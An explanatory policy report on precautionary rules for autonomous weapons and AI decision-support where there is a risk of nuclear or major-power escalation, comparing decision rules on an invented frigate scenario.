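# Precautionary rules for deploying autonomous weapons when escalation is a risk

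## Autonomous weapons, escalation and what a precautionary rule is

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces have used simple ones for decades to defend ships and bases, and several states are developing versions that operate over wider areas and attack more kinds of target. Much of the debate about these weapons concerns harm to civilians and who is responsible for wrongful deaths. A separate worry is that such a weapon, or the software advising its commanders, could help turn a limited confrontation between major powers into a nuclear exchange or a very large war. Some scholars and officials therefore want militaries to take extra care with AI-enabled systems when there are signs, even weak ones, that a conflict could escalate like this. An instruction to do so is a precautionary rule. Whoever writes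 one must decide which systems it covers, which signs count, how strong they must be and what commanders must then do.

### Weapons that choose targets and software that suggests them

The official American definition, reprinted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), covers any weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where "engage" means attack. Weapons that an operator watches and can override still count if they can pick and attack a target without further input. As the Congressional Research Service (2026) points out, the American categories depend on the operator's role and hardly at all on how advanced the technology is. A fairly crude gun can therefore qualify even though a sophisticated missile that a pilot aims at a chosen target does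 not.

States have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. Even in the American debate, people routinely conflate the sub-categories, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The official US definition may also change soon. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days from June 2026 to update the directive containing it, but the department does not appear to have published a new text by early October.

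Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun fielded on American warships, is an autonomous weapon system under the American definition when it fires by itself. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) fact file, it automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and engages anti-ship missiles, then assesses whether it has destroyed them. It is a point-defence weapon, meaning a short-range system that protects one ship, vehicle or site against incoming weapons. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, prefer to call such guns "automatic" because they repeat pre-programmed actions within tight limits and fire at inanimate objects. They reserve "autonomous" for weapons that will operate for long periods in open surroundings, against targets that may have people inside. They also concede that there is a large grey area, since some "automatic" systems already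 shoot back at the source of incoming fire.

A decision-support system is software that analyses data or recommends actions to a human, who formally decides. It does not fire weapons itself. The US military's Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines battlefield data and helps to identify targets, Arab News reported in September 2026. NATO acquired its own version in 2025. The line between these systems and weapons is also disputed. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole software-run "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right.

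### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. For example, during NATO's 1995 air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles to attack an air-defence target only because they suited the job, but Serb leaders saw this first use of cruise missiles as a major escalation.

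That was inadvertent escalation, in which one side acts deliberately but does not expect the other to see the act as escalatory. A much more serious case came in 1950, when United Nations forces drove north into Korea. American leaders had considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. China did intervene, and about two more years of fighting followed.

Accidental escalation results from an act that no one in authority intended, such as a malfunction or a navigation error. On 24 August 1940 German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, and that raid contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz. In deliberate escalation, a government knows that a step will widen or intensify the conflict and takes it anyway, as Germany did with unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War.

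The drafter of a rule has to distinguish deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation because they call for different remedies. Threats can deter deliberate escalation, but they do little to prevent inadvertent escalation, because the side responsible does not realise it is escalating. Preventing inadvertent escalation takes better knowledge of what the adversary fears, while preventing accidents takes reliable equipment and clear procedures at the front line. Real episodes also mix the types. In August 1964 two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin defended themselves for hours against attacks that never took place, and the United States then deliberately bombed North Vietnamese naval facilities.

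Catastrophic escalation means escalation to nuclear use or to large-scale war between major powers. Conventional fighting can lead to it through its effects on nuclear command and control, meaning the people, procedures and equipment a state uses to detect nuclear attacks and to order or withhold nuclear weapons. The political scientist Barry Posen argued in the 1980s that NATO could cause such escalation while using only conventional weapons. If NATO struck Soviet air-defence radars and hunted Soviet missile submarines, Soviet leaders might fear that they would soon be unable to retaliate, and might use nuclear weapons while they still could.

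There is disagreement about how often such escalation happens. CNAS (2024), another Washington think tank, argues in a commentary that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. This is a fair warning against assuming that every collision at sea will lead to a world war, but it is mostly a claim about how wars begin. Korea in 1950 and London in 1940 were escalations within existing wars, and in both cases governments authorised the responses that did the damage.

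### How AI can contribute

Speed is the most obvious way autonomous weapons could lead to escalation. A weapon that needs no radio link to an operator avoids the delay between command and response, and Altmann and Sauer expect this advantage to push even reluctant militaries towards autonomy. They cite Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, who said in 2016 that his country would delegate lethal authority only where events move too fast for people to react, but conceded that it might have to reconsider if a rival were more willing to delegate. Speed raises the risk of escalation because a commander can countermand a mistaken attack that takes ten minutes to unfold, but not one that takes two seconds. Fast weapons may also give an advantage to whoever shoots first. A 1985 definition from the US Office of Technology Assessment, which Altmann and Sauer quote, classes a weapon as destabilising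 if it adds to the incentive to launch a nuclear attack in a crisis, particularly before there is time to collect reliable information.

Decision times can shrink even when a human makes every decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign against Iran, said that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decision to shoot. Even if both statements are true, an officer with seconds to approve a recommendation has little chance of finding what is wrong with it. The usual example involves no AI. In September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds, and did not report the alert as a confirmed attack. The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Petrov later told the BBC that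 nobody would have questioned him if he had sent the report to his superiors.

Misclassification is an old problem that AI may make worse. Breeze (2023), in *Written evidence submitted to UK Parliament Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee*, gives two examples from defensive systems with some autonomy: the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and friendly fire destroyed a British Tornado in 2003. In her account, the systems misidentified the aircraft and the human commanders relied on the data without questioning it. She adds a case from intelligence analysis, in which American forces struck a convoy in Takhar, Afghanistan, in 2010 because they were tracking a phone that they believed belonged to a Taliban official. According to people who investigated the strike, the man carrying the phone was somebody else, travelling with an election candidate. The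 command responsible still maintains that it hit the right person. Machine learning models can also fail in conditions unlike those they were trained on, and a confrontation between two nuclear powers would be very different from ordinary training data.

There is less evidence about how opposing systems interact. Altmann and Sauer mention the danger that autonomous weapons could destroy their own side's forces before anyone can intervene, and a similar worry applies to encounters between opposing forces. One side might program its patrol drones to close in on any craft that switches on a targeting radar, while the other programs its drones to switch on a targeting radar when anything closes in. Although each program is sensible alone, together they would produce a confrontation within seconds. Neither side could have tested for this, because neither has the other's software. This argument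 is based on how such systems work, not on a recorded case.

An adversary may also misread why a weapon fired. When a crewed aircraft fires, the adversary can assume that the pilot meant to, and probably that someone gave permission. If the aircraft is uncrewed, the adversary has to guess whether the cause was an order, a standing instruction or a fault. It may mistake a malfunction for an attack, or a deliberate warning shot for a malfunction.

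Autonomous weapons could also reduce the risk of escalation if people program them for restraint. Altmann and Sauer report proponents' argument that machines could delay returning fire because they feel no fear and have no instinct for self-preservation. Breeze similarly proposes that, in cases of doubt, a defensive system should risk its own destruction before it risks human life.

### The three parts of a precautionary rule

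A precautionary rule requires a protective measure against a grave harm before there is proof that the harm will occur. Every such rule has the form "if there is evidence of at least strength *t* that harm *H* may follow, take measure *M*."

*H* has to be grave enough to justify acting early. Here it is catastrophic escalation, because a rule that named "tension" or "incidents" instead would apply nearly all the time. The evidence has to fall short of proof, since a rule that required proof would be an ordinary duty to respond to a known danger. For military use, the drafter specifies both warning signs and a threshold. Warning signs are observable events or conditions that the rule names as evidence of possible catastrophic escalation. The threshold is the strength of evidence at which the rule requires or permits an action. *M* is the response, such as holding fire or asking for human approval.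 Without it, the rule would only be a warning, with no action attached. Competing versions differ over how demanding each part should be and whether the rule requires the response or merely permits it.

Existing policy has a similar structure but addresses a different danger. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it cannot meet this condition, it must break off the attack or obtain further input from the operator. The condition concerns a single engagement, however, so a weapon could stay within every limit while the crisis around it became far more dangerous.

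The law of war has a similarly named duty to take precautions in attack, set out in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian, and must not launch the attack if they expect civilian losses to be excessive in relation to the military advantage. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time. Breeze calls this duty the "precautionary principle" of humanitarian law, which could easily mislead readers into thinking that the law already deals with escalation.

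Complying with Article 57, which requires precautions to protect civilians, prevents escalation only by accident. Suppose a missile destroys an unstaffed early-warning radar. The radar is a military object and there are no civilians for miles, so the attack may satisfy Article 57 completely. But it may persuade a nuclear-armed government that an enemy is disabling its warning system before a first strike. An attack can also violate Article 57 and kill many civilians without making nuclear war more likely. A commander needs to comply with both Article 57 and the precautionary rule on escalation, and complying with one is no evidence of complying with the other.

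### A frigate in a strait

This report tests each step of the drafting on a single invented case. Two nuclear-armed states are in a crisis but not at war. One state's frigate is escorting merchant ships through a strait, and the other state controls one shore. The frigate carries a Phalanx-type gun for point defence and software that labels radar contacts for the officers on watch. The frigate's interceptors, which fly around the convoy, are small uncrewed aircraft designed to destroy drones and missiles, but they could also bring down a crewed aircraft. The captain can set them to fire on their own, to require human approval before each shot, or to hold fire.

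The interceptors are an autonomous weapon system only when they are set to fire without an officer's approval. In the other setting, they find and propose targets, and an officer decides whether to fire. Because the same machines can operate either way, a rule about deployment has to cover settings as well as equipment.

Now an object appears ten kilometres away, heading for the convoy and sending no identification. The software labels it an attack drone. At 50 metres per second, a plausible speed for a small propeller-driven drone, it will arrive in 200 seconds. A cruise missile at 250 metres per second would take 40 seconds. If approval takes 30 seconds, it uses 15 per cent of the available time against the drone and 75 per cent against the missile.

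The captain can make two kinds of mistake, and either can escalate the crisis. A false alarm is a report of an attack when there is none. For example, the object is a patrol aircraft with a faulty transponder, the interceptors destroy it and kill its crew, and the coastal state must decide how to respond. A missed attack is a real attack that the captain does not recognise or does not answer in time. The frigate or a tanker burns, and the captain's own government comes under pressure to retaliate.

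Critics of precautionary rules have two main objections, and both apply to this captain. The first is that the rules are vague. Almost any crisis between nuclear powers contains some sign that it could end terribly, so a rule that requires the captain to take care when catastrophe is possible either always applies or leaves her to guess when it does, and two captains with the same orders may do opposite things. The second is that the rules cause paralysis. Critics fear that a duty to hesitate on weak evidence will lead to the loss of ships and lives, and that an adversary who learns of the duty will exploit it by deliberately creating the signs that trigger it. Current American policy on defence against drones addresses a similar concern about delay. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises a September 2026 memorandum that instructs commanders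 to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, although the memorandum concerns approvals for getting systems into service and leaves the rules for operating them unchanged.

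## Choosing the form of the rule

Most candidate forms for a precautionary rule come from environmental policy, where regulators must make decisions about pollutants or climate change before the science is complete. The frigate's captain must also decide with incomplete knowledge, and she has much less time. She can list what might happen if her interceptors destroy the unidentified object heading for the convoy, but nobody can tell her how likely destroying it is to lead to nuclear war.

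Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, in which people can identify the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) quotes John Maynard Keynes, who gave the prospect of a European war as an example. The captain does know some probabilities, because her navy can run trials to find out how often the software mislabels a patrol aircraft as a drone. But no trial can measure how the coastal state would respond to losing a patrol aircraft. The forms below differ mainly in how they handle what trials cannot measure.

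### Giving the bad forecast more weight

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the German philosopher Hans Jonas argued that modern technology had come to threaten the continuity of human life. With stakes that high, he thought, people should give the bad forecast more weight than the good one, partly because we recognise the evils we must avoid more easily than the goods we hope to achieve. Fear is therefore a useful guide to what needs protecting, in his view. Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, apply his reasoning to autonomous weapons. They argue that fear of machines attacking without meaningful human control should prompt public debate about limits, and that governments, armed forces and technology companies should not settle those limits alone.

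Suppose the captain tries to follow Jonas's principle. One of her officers thinks the object is a patrol aircraft and predicts that shooting it down will start a war. Another thinks it is an attack drone and predicts that letting it set a tanker on fire will start a war. Because both officers predict war, the principle gives her no way to choose between their forecasts.

Jonas's rule is more useful to a defence minister months before a crisis than to a captain during one. Suppose some engineers tell the minister that the interceptors will be reliable when they fire without approval, while others expect them to misfire in a crisis. The automatic setting would save the navy some seconds if the optimists are right, but may cause a war if they are wrong. A minister who followed Jonas would withhold the setting until the optimists had better evidence. The pessimists would still need some evidence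 too, because anyone can imagine a disaster following from any piece of equipment, or from the lack of it. Kritski and Almeida's article is about how societies come to regulate a technology, and it contains nothing that a captain could carry out as an order.

### Avoiding the worst outcome

Maximin is a more exact rule that selects the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrated it in 2006 with an example that Sunstein reproduces. Option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin selects B, because a slap is better than a bullet. If the $100 and the slap were both almost certain, A might be the better choice, so the example works only when the probabilities are unknown.

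Gardiner limited maximin to decisions that meet certain conditions. He took three of them from John Rawls, who had used the rule in his theory of justice. The chooser must have no reliable probabilities, she must care little about the gains she gives up by playing safe, and the other options must carry outcomes she could hardly accept. Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic. In summarizing Gardiner's view in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel also lists the condition that the precaution must be sure to avoid the catastrophe.

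For the captain, the possible outcomes look like this:

| Setting | The object is a patrol aircraft | The object is an attack drone |
|---|---|---|
| Fire without approval | Crew killed, possible war | Drone destroyed |
| Officer approves each shot | Crew spared, unless the officer errs | Drone destroyed, unless the officer errs |
| Hold fire | Aircraft flies past | Ship hit, possible war |

An officer's error can also lead to war, so the worst outcome is the same in every row and maximin cannot rank the three settings. The captain could break the tie by counting only the immediate deaths, but then she would no longer be applying a rule about catastrophic escalation. The answer also depends on how far ahead she looks. Holding fire seems safest if she considers only the moment of firing, but it may not if she also considers the following day.

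Gardiner's own version does not apply to this decision because the decision does not meet all his conditions. The captain cares a great deal about protecting the convoy, which she would give up by holding fire, and holding fire does not guarantee peace.

His version does apply to some of her less urgent decisions. Suppose that on the previous day the interceptors' patrol route passes close to the coastal state's early-warning radar. Moving the route uses a little more fuel and barely weakens the escort. Nobody knows how likely the coastal state is to mistake an armed aircraft near its radar for the start of a first strike, but the possibility is realistic. The captain should move the route. Strictly, even this decision doesn't fully meet Gardiner's conditions, because it removes only one of the ways a war could start.

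Steel objects that these conditions make the decision too easy. When a precaution has almost no downside and is certain to work, several rival decision rules also recommend it, so the easy case doesn't show what to do once the conditions are loosened. He is right that this makes Gardiner's rule a poor foundation for a general theory. The objection matters less to someone drafting naval orders, because a busy crew can easily neglect even a precaution with almost no downside if nobody has written it down.

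*There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner, denies that any single rule captures what people mean by precaution. Its examples come from navigation, where several different practices together match our intuitions better than Gardiner's principle does, and where it makes no sense to rank those practices from weak to strong. If that is correct, the drafter doesn't need one rule to cover every order, and can use different forms for orders about patrol routes and orders about firing.

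### Asking for more evidence when the precaution costs more

Sunstein thought Gardiner's rule was on the right track but risked being trivial, because in real disputes removing a danger almost always means giving something up. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, he therefore drops the condition that the chooser must have little to lose, which results in his Anti-Catastrophe Principle. According to his *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (2005), this principle applies to catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities, and it directs regulators to identify the worst-case scenarios and choose the approach that eliminates the worst of them.

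The principle has a limit, because a more expensive precaution needs more evidence to justify it. Sunstein illustrates this with global warming. He thinks every country should pay $2 million if that would remove the danger of catastrophe, but if the price were a 50 per cent cut in living standards worldwide, he would first want to see a demonstrable probability of catastrophe, and "a not-so-low one".

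This gives the captain an answer that maximin could not. Asking an officer to approve a shot at the slow object takes 30 of the 200 seconds available, so a weak indication that somebody may be on board is enough to justify asking. Holding fire could lead to the loss of a tanker and its crew, so she needs much better evidence to do that. If the object were a missile arriving in 40 seconds, asking for approval would use up most of the time and be nearly as dangerous as holding fire, so she should demand nearly as much evidence for it.

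Sunstein (2006) argues in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* that when a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. The captain could keep such an option by sending an interceptor to fly beside the slow object with its weapon on hold. Its camera might show a cockpit, and if it does not, she can still fire. Shooting at once would give up that choice. She may have no such option against the missile, because waiting could let it hit a tanker, which is also irreversible.

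By 2024 Sunstein had become more hesitant, warning that eliminating the worst case causes serious problems if doing so imposes high risks and costs, gives up large benefits or creates uncertain risks of its own. Holding fire near a hostile shore could easily do all of these. The Anti-Catastrophe Principle also requires someone to rank the precautions by cost. A captain cannot do that in 40 seconds, so a rule in this form must include a ranking made in advance.

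### Holding the precaution to its own standard

Critics, including Sunstein, also argue that a strict precautionary rule can forbid every option. Steel tries to solve this problem, beginning with a restriction on which rules are acceptable. He holds that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction against a serious threat, so a regulator should avoid any decision rule that scientific uncertainty can paralyse. Each application then needs a condition about the harm (*H* in the formula given earlier), a condition about the state of knowledge (*t*) and a recommended precaution (*M*). Steel lets all three vary from case to case and calls each combination a "version" of the principle.

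The precaution must also be proportionate to the threat, which Steel judges by two tests. A precaution is consistent if the version of the precautionary principle that justifies it does not also recommend against it. It is efficient if every less burdensome precaution fails the consistency test.

The drafter can test versions of the rule on the frigate example. The order "if firing might possibly lead to a catastrophic war, hold fire" fails because holding fire might possibly lead to one too, so the same standard also forbids holding fire. A second version requires specific evidence instead of a bare possibility, and its precaution is milder: "if specific evidence suggests that firing could lead to a catastrophic war, an officer must approve the shot". The slow object is flying a route that the coastal state's patrols often use, which is specific evidence that it may have a crew. This version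 passes because there is no equally specific evidence that spending 30 of the 200 seconds on approval could lead to a war.

If the missile's radar has locked on to a tanker, the captain has specific evidence that delay will lead to a hit and that her government may retaliate. The approval requirement therefore no longer passes, and she needs either a different precaution or none. An order in this form has to distinguish between fast and slow objects, or at least between situations with and without time to spare.

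Consistency also guards against a misuse of precaution. A naval officer might use precautionary reasoning to argue that weak signs of an attack justify shooting first, because the harm of a missed attack would be so grave. Steel discusses pre-emptive war, using the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as an example. If no version of the precautionary principle can consistently recommend such a war, the principle cannot justify it. Similarly, if weak signs of an attack are enough to justify shooting, equally weak signs that shooting will start a war are enough to forbid it.

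Steel also explains why it is not enough to require a minimum level of evidence before the rule applies. The evidence that the precaution itself would cause harm may also meet that minimum, and the rule would then contradict itself again.

Steel's own approach has a weakness for military use because it leaves the drafter free to choose the standard of evidence. A drafter who wants the interceptors to fire can look for a standard that the signs of attack meet but the signs of a crew do not. Steel's tests narrow this choice but don't settle it. A navy could reduce the problem by fixing the standard before the ship sails and applying it equally to evidence for and against firing.

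### Acting before the weapon is in the strait

All the forms so far leave the captain with something to decide, but Garcia's proposal would take one decision away. *Future arms, technologies, and international law* (Garcia, 2016) argues for "preventive security governance", by which Garcia means writing new or more specific global norms, drawn from existing international law, where the rules are missing or imprecise. For autonomous weapons, she wants a treaty that prohibits them before they spread and that targets the delegation of authority to kill rather than a particular category of hardware.

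The effect on the frigate depends on the scope of the ban. Garcia quotes a 2015 open letter from AI and robotics researchers that proposed banning offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. That ban would probably not cover interceptors protecting a convoy. Garcia also describes campaign groups that want to forbid machines from making any decision to kill, even in defence. Under that ban, the captain could not use the automatic setting, at least when the target might be a crewed aircraft. She could still approve a mistaken shot if her software had mislabelled the object.

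Garcia is mostly concerned with civilians and accountability, although she also worries that these weapons will lower the threshold for starting a war and that algorithms from different countries will interact unpredictably. Her precedents are weak support for a rule about escalation. She names two weapons that states banned pre-emptively, expanding bullets in 1899 and blinding lasers in the 1990s, but both bans were a response to the needless injury the weapons were designed to cause. It is harder to persuade a government to give up a weapon because it might lead to a war than because it causes an injury the government can easily picture. Garcia acknowledges that states usually oppose pre-emptive bans and that campaigns struggle without evidence of existing harm.

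In *Autonomy and uncertainty*, Bhuta and Pantazopoulos (2016) would first ask whether international law sets any standards for how states design, test, verify and authorise autonomous weapons. They object to defining these weapons as systems that can already identify, track and attack targets in compliance with the law, because a lawyer can then only reply that the weapon is acceptable if the engineers' claims are true.

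A navy can ask that legal question about escalation too. Before the frigate leaves port, somebody should have tested the interceptors against patrol aircraft with broken transponders, and a named official should have authorised the automatic setting for this strait. These precautions determine which settings the captain has and how far she can trust the label on her screen, though they don't otherwise help her once the object appears.

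### Weighing risks against benefits

The main alternative to a precautionary rule is to treat escalation as one risk among others and weigh it against the weapon's benefits. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, does this for AI in the nuclear enterprise, meaning the weapons, the missiles and aircraft that deliver them, and the systems that control them. He has little hope for the kind of treaty Garcia wants, because inspectors can count missile silos but cannot tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code it is running. He therefore expects states to manage the risk mostly by limiting their own use of AI.

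Lin lists six features that make an application of AI less risky:

- mistakes have minor consequences;
- a similar application exists in the commercial world;
- people have time to review the output;
- there is a clear ground truth to check the output against;
- the rest of the system can work without the AI;
- there is some way to limit the damage if it fails.

The more of the features on this list an application has, the more likely it is to make sense. The list is meant for nuclear systems, but one of Lin's examples shows why it is worth applying more widely. He imagines an AI with authority to make non-nuclear attacks on satellites. The country that loses the satellites might also use them for its nuclear forces, and could see the attacks as a strategic threat. The AI would then have raised the risk of nuclear war without being part of any nuclear system.

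The frigate's interceptors do badly on Lin's list when they fire without approval. A mistake could be disastrous, no company shoots down aircraft commercially, and nobody reviews the decision or can undo it. In their favour, the crew can switch off the automatic setting, and investigators can establish afterwards whether the object was a drone. They cannot always establish whether it was going to attack, and Lin considers judgements of intent a poor use of AI. If an officer approves each shot at slow objects, there is time to review the decision and a chance to stop a mistake. A navy using Lin's list would therefore prefer the approval setting, though that setting would lose most of its advantage against fast missiles.

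Lin says that his six criteria have no common scale, so he looks at how many are present. But counting them treats them all as equally important. With software that plans strikes on early-warning satellites, for example, commercial operators already track satellites, and planners have days to review the output, can check it against known orbits, and could do the work without AI. The software therefore meets four of the six criteria, even though it could start a nuclear war. For escalation, the severity of the consequences has to count for more than the other five criteria.

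A risk matrix does give severity its own axis. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, adapt a framework from the UN's climate panel. An assessor first looks at the hazard, at who and what is exposed to it, at how vulnerable they are and at the measures that could reduce the harm. For the frigate, these would include how freely the interceptors can fire, the aircrews using the strait, the chance that an aircraft's transponder is broken and the ability to recall an interceptor in flight. The assessor then estimates likelihood and severity and reads off a rating:

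| Severity | 0–0.20 | 0.20–0.40 | 0.40–0.60 | 0.60–0.80 | 0.80–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Moderate | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
| Light | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
| Minimal | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

The original likelihood axis has a percentage sign, but the scale in the text goes from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain), so the first column covers chances of up to one in five.

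Suppose the frigate's staff guess that using the automatic setting throughout the crisis carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of nuclear war. The harm is major and the likelihood is in the first column, so the rating is low. It would also be low if the chance were 19 in 100. Suppose the same setting also has a 90 per cent chance of causing light harm, such as debris injuring ten sailors. That risk is rated high. If a nuclear war would kill ten million people, a 1 in 1,000 chance of one means 10,000 expected deaths, yet the matrix rates this risk below the risk of injuring ten sailors. These figures are invented, but any remote chance of an enormous harm will produce the same reversal.

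Blanchard and colleagues offer a partial correction. They want assessors to record how strong the knowledge behind each estimate is and to adjust the likelihood when that knowledge is weak. In their example, a low but weakly supported estimate of mistaken targeting could rank alongside a well-supported estimate in the 0.20–0.40 band. The staff's guess about nuclear war certainly has weak support, and moving it up one band changes the rating from low to high.

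Even with this correction, the matrix handles a remote chance of nuclear war poorly. Every estimate of how a nuclear-armed government will react to an incident has weak support, so the correction would raise them all. Firing would be rated high risk, but so would holding fire, because a burning tanker could also lead to war. Like maximin, the corrected matrix would give the captain no way to choose between them. It would also still give probabilities of 1 in 1,000 and 19 in 100 the same rating, although most governments would treat those very differently.

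The rating also affects what comes next. Blanchard and colleagues do not think a matrix can settle policy by itself, and they weigh its result against the reasons for using the weapon with a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

*W* = (*I* × *W*ₓ) / (*C* × *W*ᵧ)

*I* is how seriously the weapon interferes with a principle, which depends largely on the risk rating. *C* is how much the competing interest matters in the situation, and *W*ₓ and *W*ᵧ are the general importance of the principle and of the interest. A higher result favours protecting the principle. The principles come from the law of war and just war theory, but the method allows for others, so a drafter could add the avoidance of catastrophic escalation.

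They decline to assign numbers, but an example with invented ones shows that the decision can depend on whether someone remembers to correct the rating for weak knowledge. Suppose interference and importance are each scored as 1, 2 or 4, and the principle and the interest are equally important in general. Protecting the convoy scores 2. If a low rating means an interference score of 1, dividing it by 2 gives 0.5, and the navy uses the automatic setting. If the correction raises the rating to high, with a score of 4, the result is 2, and the navy does not use it.

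Blanchard and colleagues present the matrix as a starting point and mention replacements such as continuous scales. A navy that wants to keep the matrix could add a row for catastrophic harm in which no cell is rated low or negligible, and divide the first column into much narrower bands. The new row would work as a precautionary rule, because a small and poorly supported likelihood of catastrophic harm would be enough to require action.

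### Which form suits which decision

Weighing risks against benefits is the better choice when the navy has real data and could recover from the worst outcome. It suits questions such as how many interceptors fail in heavy rain, or how often the software mistakes a fishing boat for a patrol boat. The method does not always require a full set of probabilities. Sunstein gives the example of a regulation that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion, which is worth adopting wherever in that range the truth lies. The method fails when the range runs from no benefit at all to the prevention of a nuclear war. Lin's list is most useful to a ministry sorting through dozens of proposed applications, provided that the ministry never lets a good score on other items offset catastrophic stakes.

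Jonas's principle is also one for ministers to apply when experts disagree about a new capability and waiting for better evidence would do little harm. It is a poor guide once a rival has weapons that only the new capability can defend against, because the forecasts are then bad both for adopting it and for going without it. A treaty like Garcia's is the right form if no captain could use a setting safely, however good her orders, and if enough states would agree to give it up. Standards for testing and authorisation, which Bhuta and Pantazopoulos ask about, are worth having whichever other form a navy chooses.

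For standing orders at sea, Gardiner's limited maximin suits precautions with almost no drawbacks, such as keeping armed aircraft away from the other side's early-warning radars. These orders can be absolute, because an officer loses nothing important by obeying them. Sunstein's principle suits precautions with real but bearable drawbacks, as long as somebody has ranked them in advance.

Steel's form is the best of these for the decision to fire, because it is the only one that requires the drafter to check whether the precaution could itself cause the war. Combined with Sunstein's scale, it gives an order like this: when there is specific evidence that an attack could lead to catastrophic escalation, take the least burdensome measure that would reduce that danger, unless equally good evidence shows that the measure could also lead to catastrophic escalation. Under this order, the captain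 would have an officer approve a shot at the slow object, but she would not have to wait for approval to fire at the missile with its radar locked on a tanker.

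## Deciding which systems and decisions the rule covers

An order about attacks binds the frigate's captain only when she is about to fire, but other people and machines in the same crisis could also start a war. Her ship might carry underwater drones that follow submarines. Ashore, planning software might recommend which coastal radars to bomb if fighting begins, and a warning centre in each capital watches for missiles. A rule that covered only her interceptors would miss all of these, while one that covered every military use of software would require more approvals than her navy could handle.

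Five classes of system matter most. They differ in how they could lead to catastrophic escalation and in how long people have to prevent it.

### Point defence

The frigate's Phalanx has very little time to act and could start a crisis by shooting down a crewed aircraft that flew too close. But it fires only at targets near the ship, so it cannot destroy a distant early-warning radar, and its owner has a fair chance of explaining a mistake as self-defence.

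The rule should govern when the crew switches on the automatic mode, because a fast missile would often get through if an officer had to approve each burst. The captain could leave the mode off while the only aircraft nearby are airliners and patrol planes, and switch it on when there is some sign of a missile threat. She could also broadcast how close pilots can come before they risk being shot at.

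According to ExecutiveGov, the September 2026 American memorandum on defence against drones forbids a second safety review of equipment that a service has already cleared for the same purpose, unless a "material change" has made it riskier. That is sensible when a gun moves from one desert base to another, but a drafter worried about escalation would specify that moving it within range of a nuclear-armed rival's aircraft counts as a material change, even though the gun itself is the same.

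The frigate's interceptors also defend ships, but they travel over too wide an area to belong in this class. When the captain sets them to fire on their own, they are more like weapons that search for targets.

### Autonomous weapons that search for targets

The operator of a search weapon gives it an area and a description of a target, and it attacks whatever matches. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, detects radar signals and destroys the transmitter. Just Security describes a newer Russian drone, the V2U, which can reportedly use AI to find and attack targets when jamming has cut its link to an operator.

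The target description may also fit something the commander would never have chosen. Suppose she sends a Harpy-type drone against the coastal state's air-defence radars, and one radar in the search area also feeds that country's missile-warning network. The drone can't distinguish that radar from the others, and nobody can call it back if the enemy is jamming its radio. If it destroys the radar, the coastal state loses part of its nuclear warning system during a crisis.

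The commander has more time here than with point defence, because her main decision comes before launch. The rule can therefore require a named officer to set the search area and a time limit, and to check that nothing connected with nuclear forces lies inside the area. The rule must also cover targets that move. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and American policy does not make clear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. A precautionary rule could require fresh approval at that point, and make the drones abandon the attack without it.

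The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) goes further and recommends binding rules under which an autonomous weapon deactivates itself whenever it loses radio contact with its controllers. This would protect the warning radar, but it would remove one of the main reasons for buying such weapons, and an enemy could defeat a whole attack by jamming the radio link. Few navies would accept the restriction everywhere, but it is easier to justify where a stray attack could hit nuclear forces or their warning systems.

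### Conventional systems that threaten nuclear forces

Some systems can cause escalation without firing. Several nuclear-armed states rely on missile submarines or mobile launchers because an enemy cannot destroy them in a surprise attack if it cannot find them. The retired American general Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that AI able to locate these weapons reliably could make the state that owns them doubt that it could retaliate. That doubt would give the state a reason to strike first.

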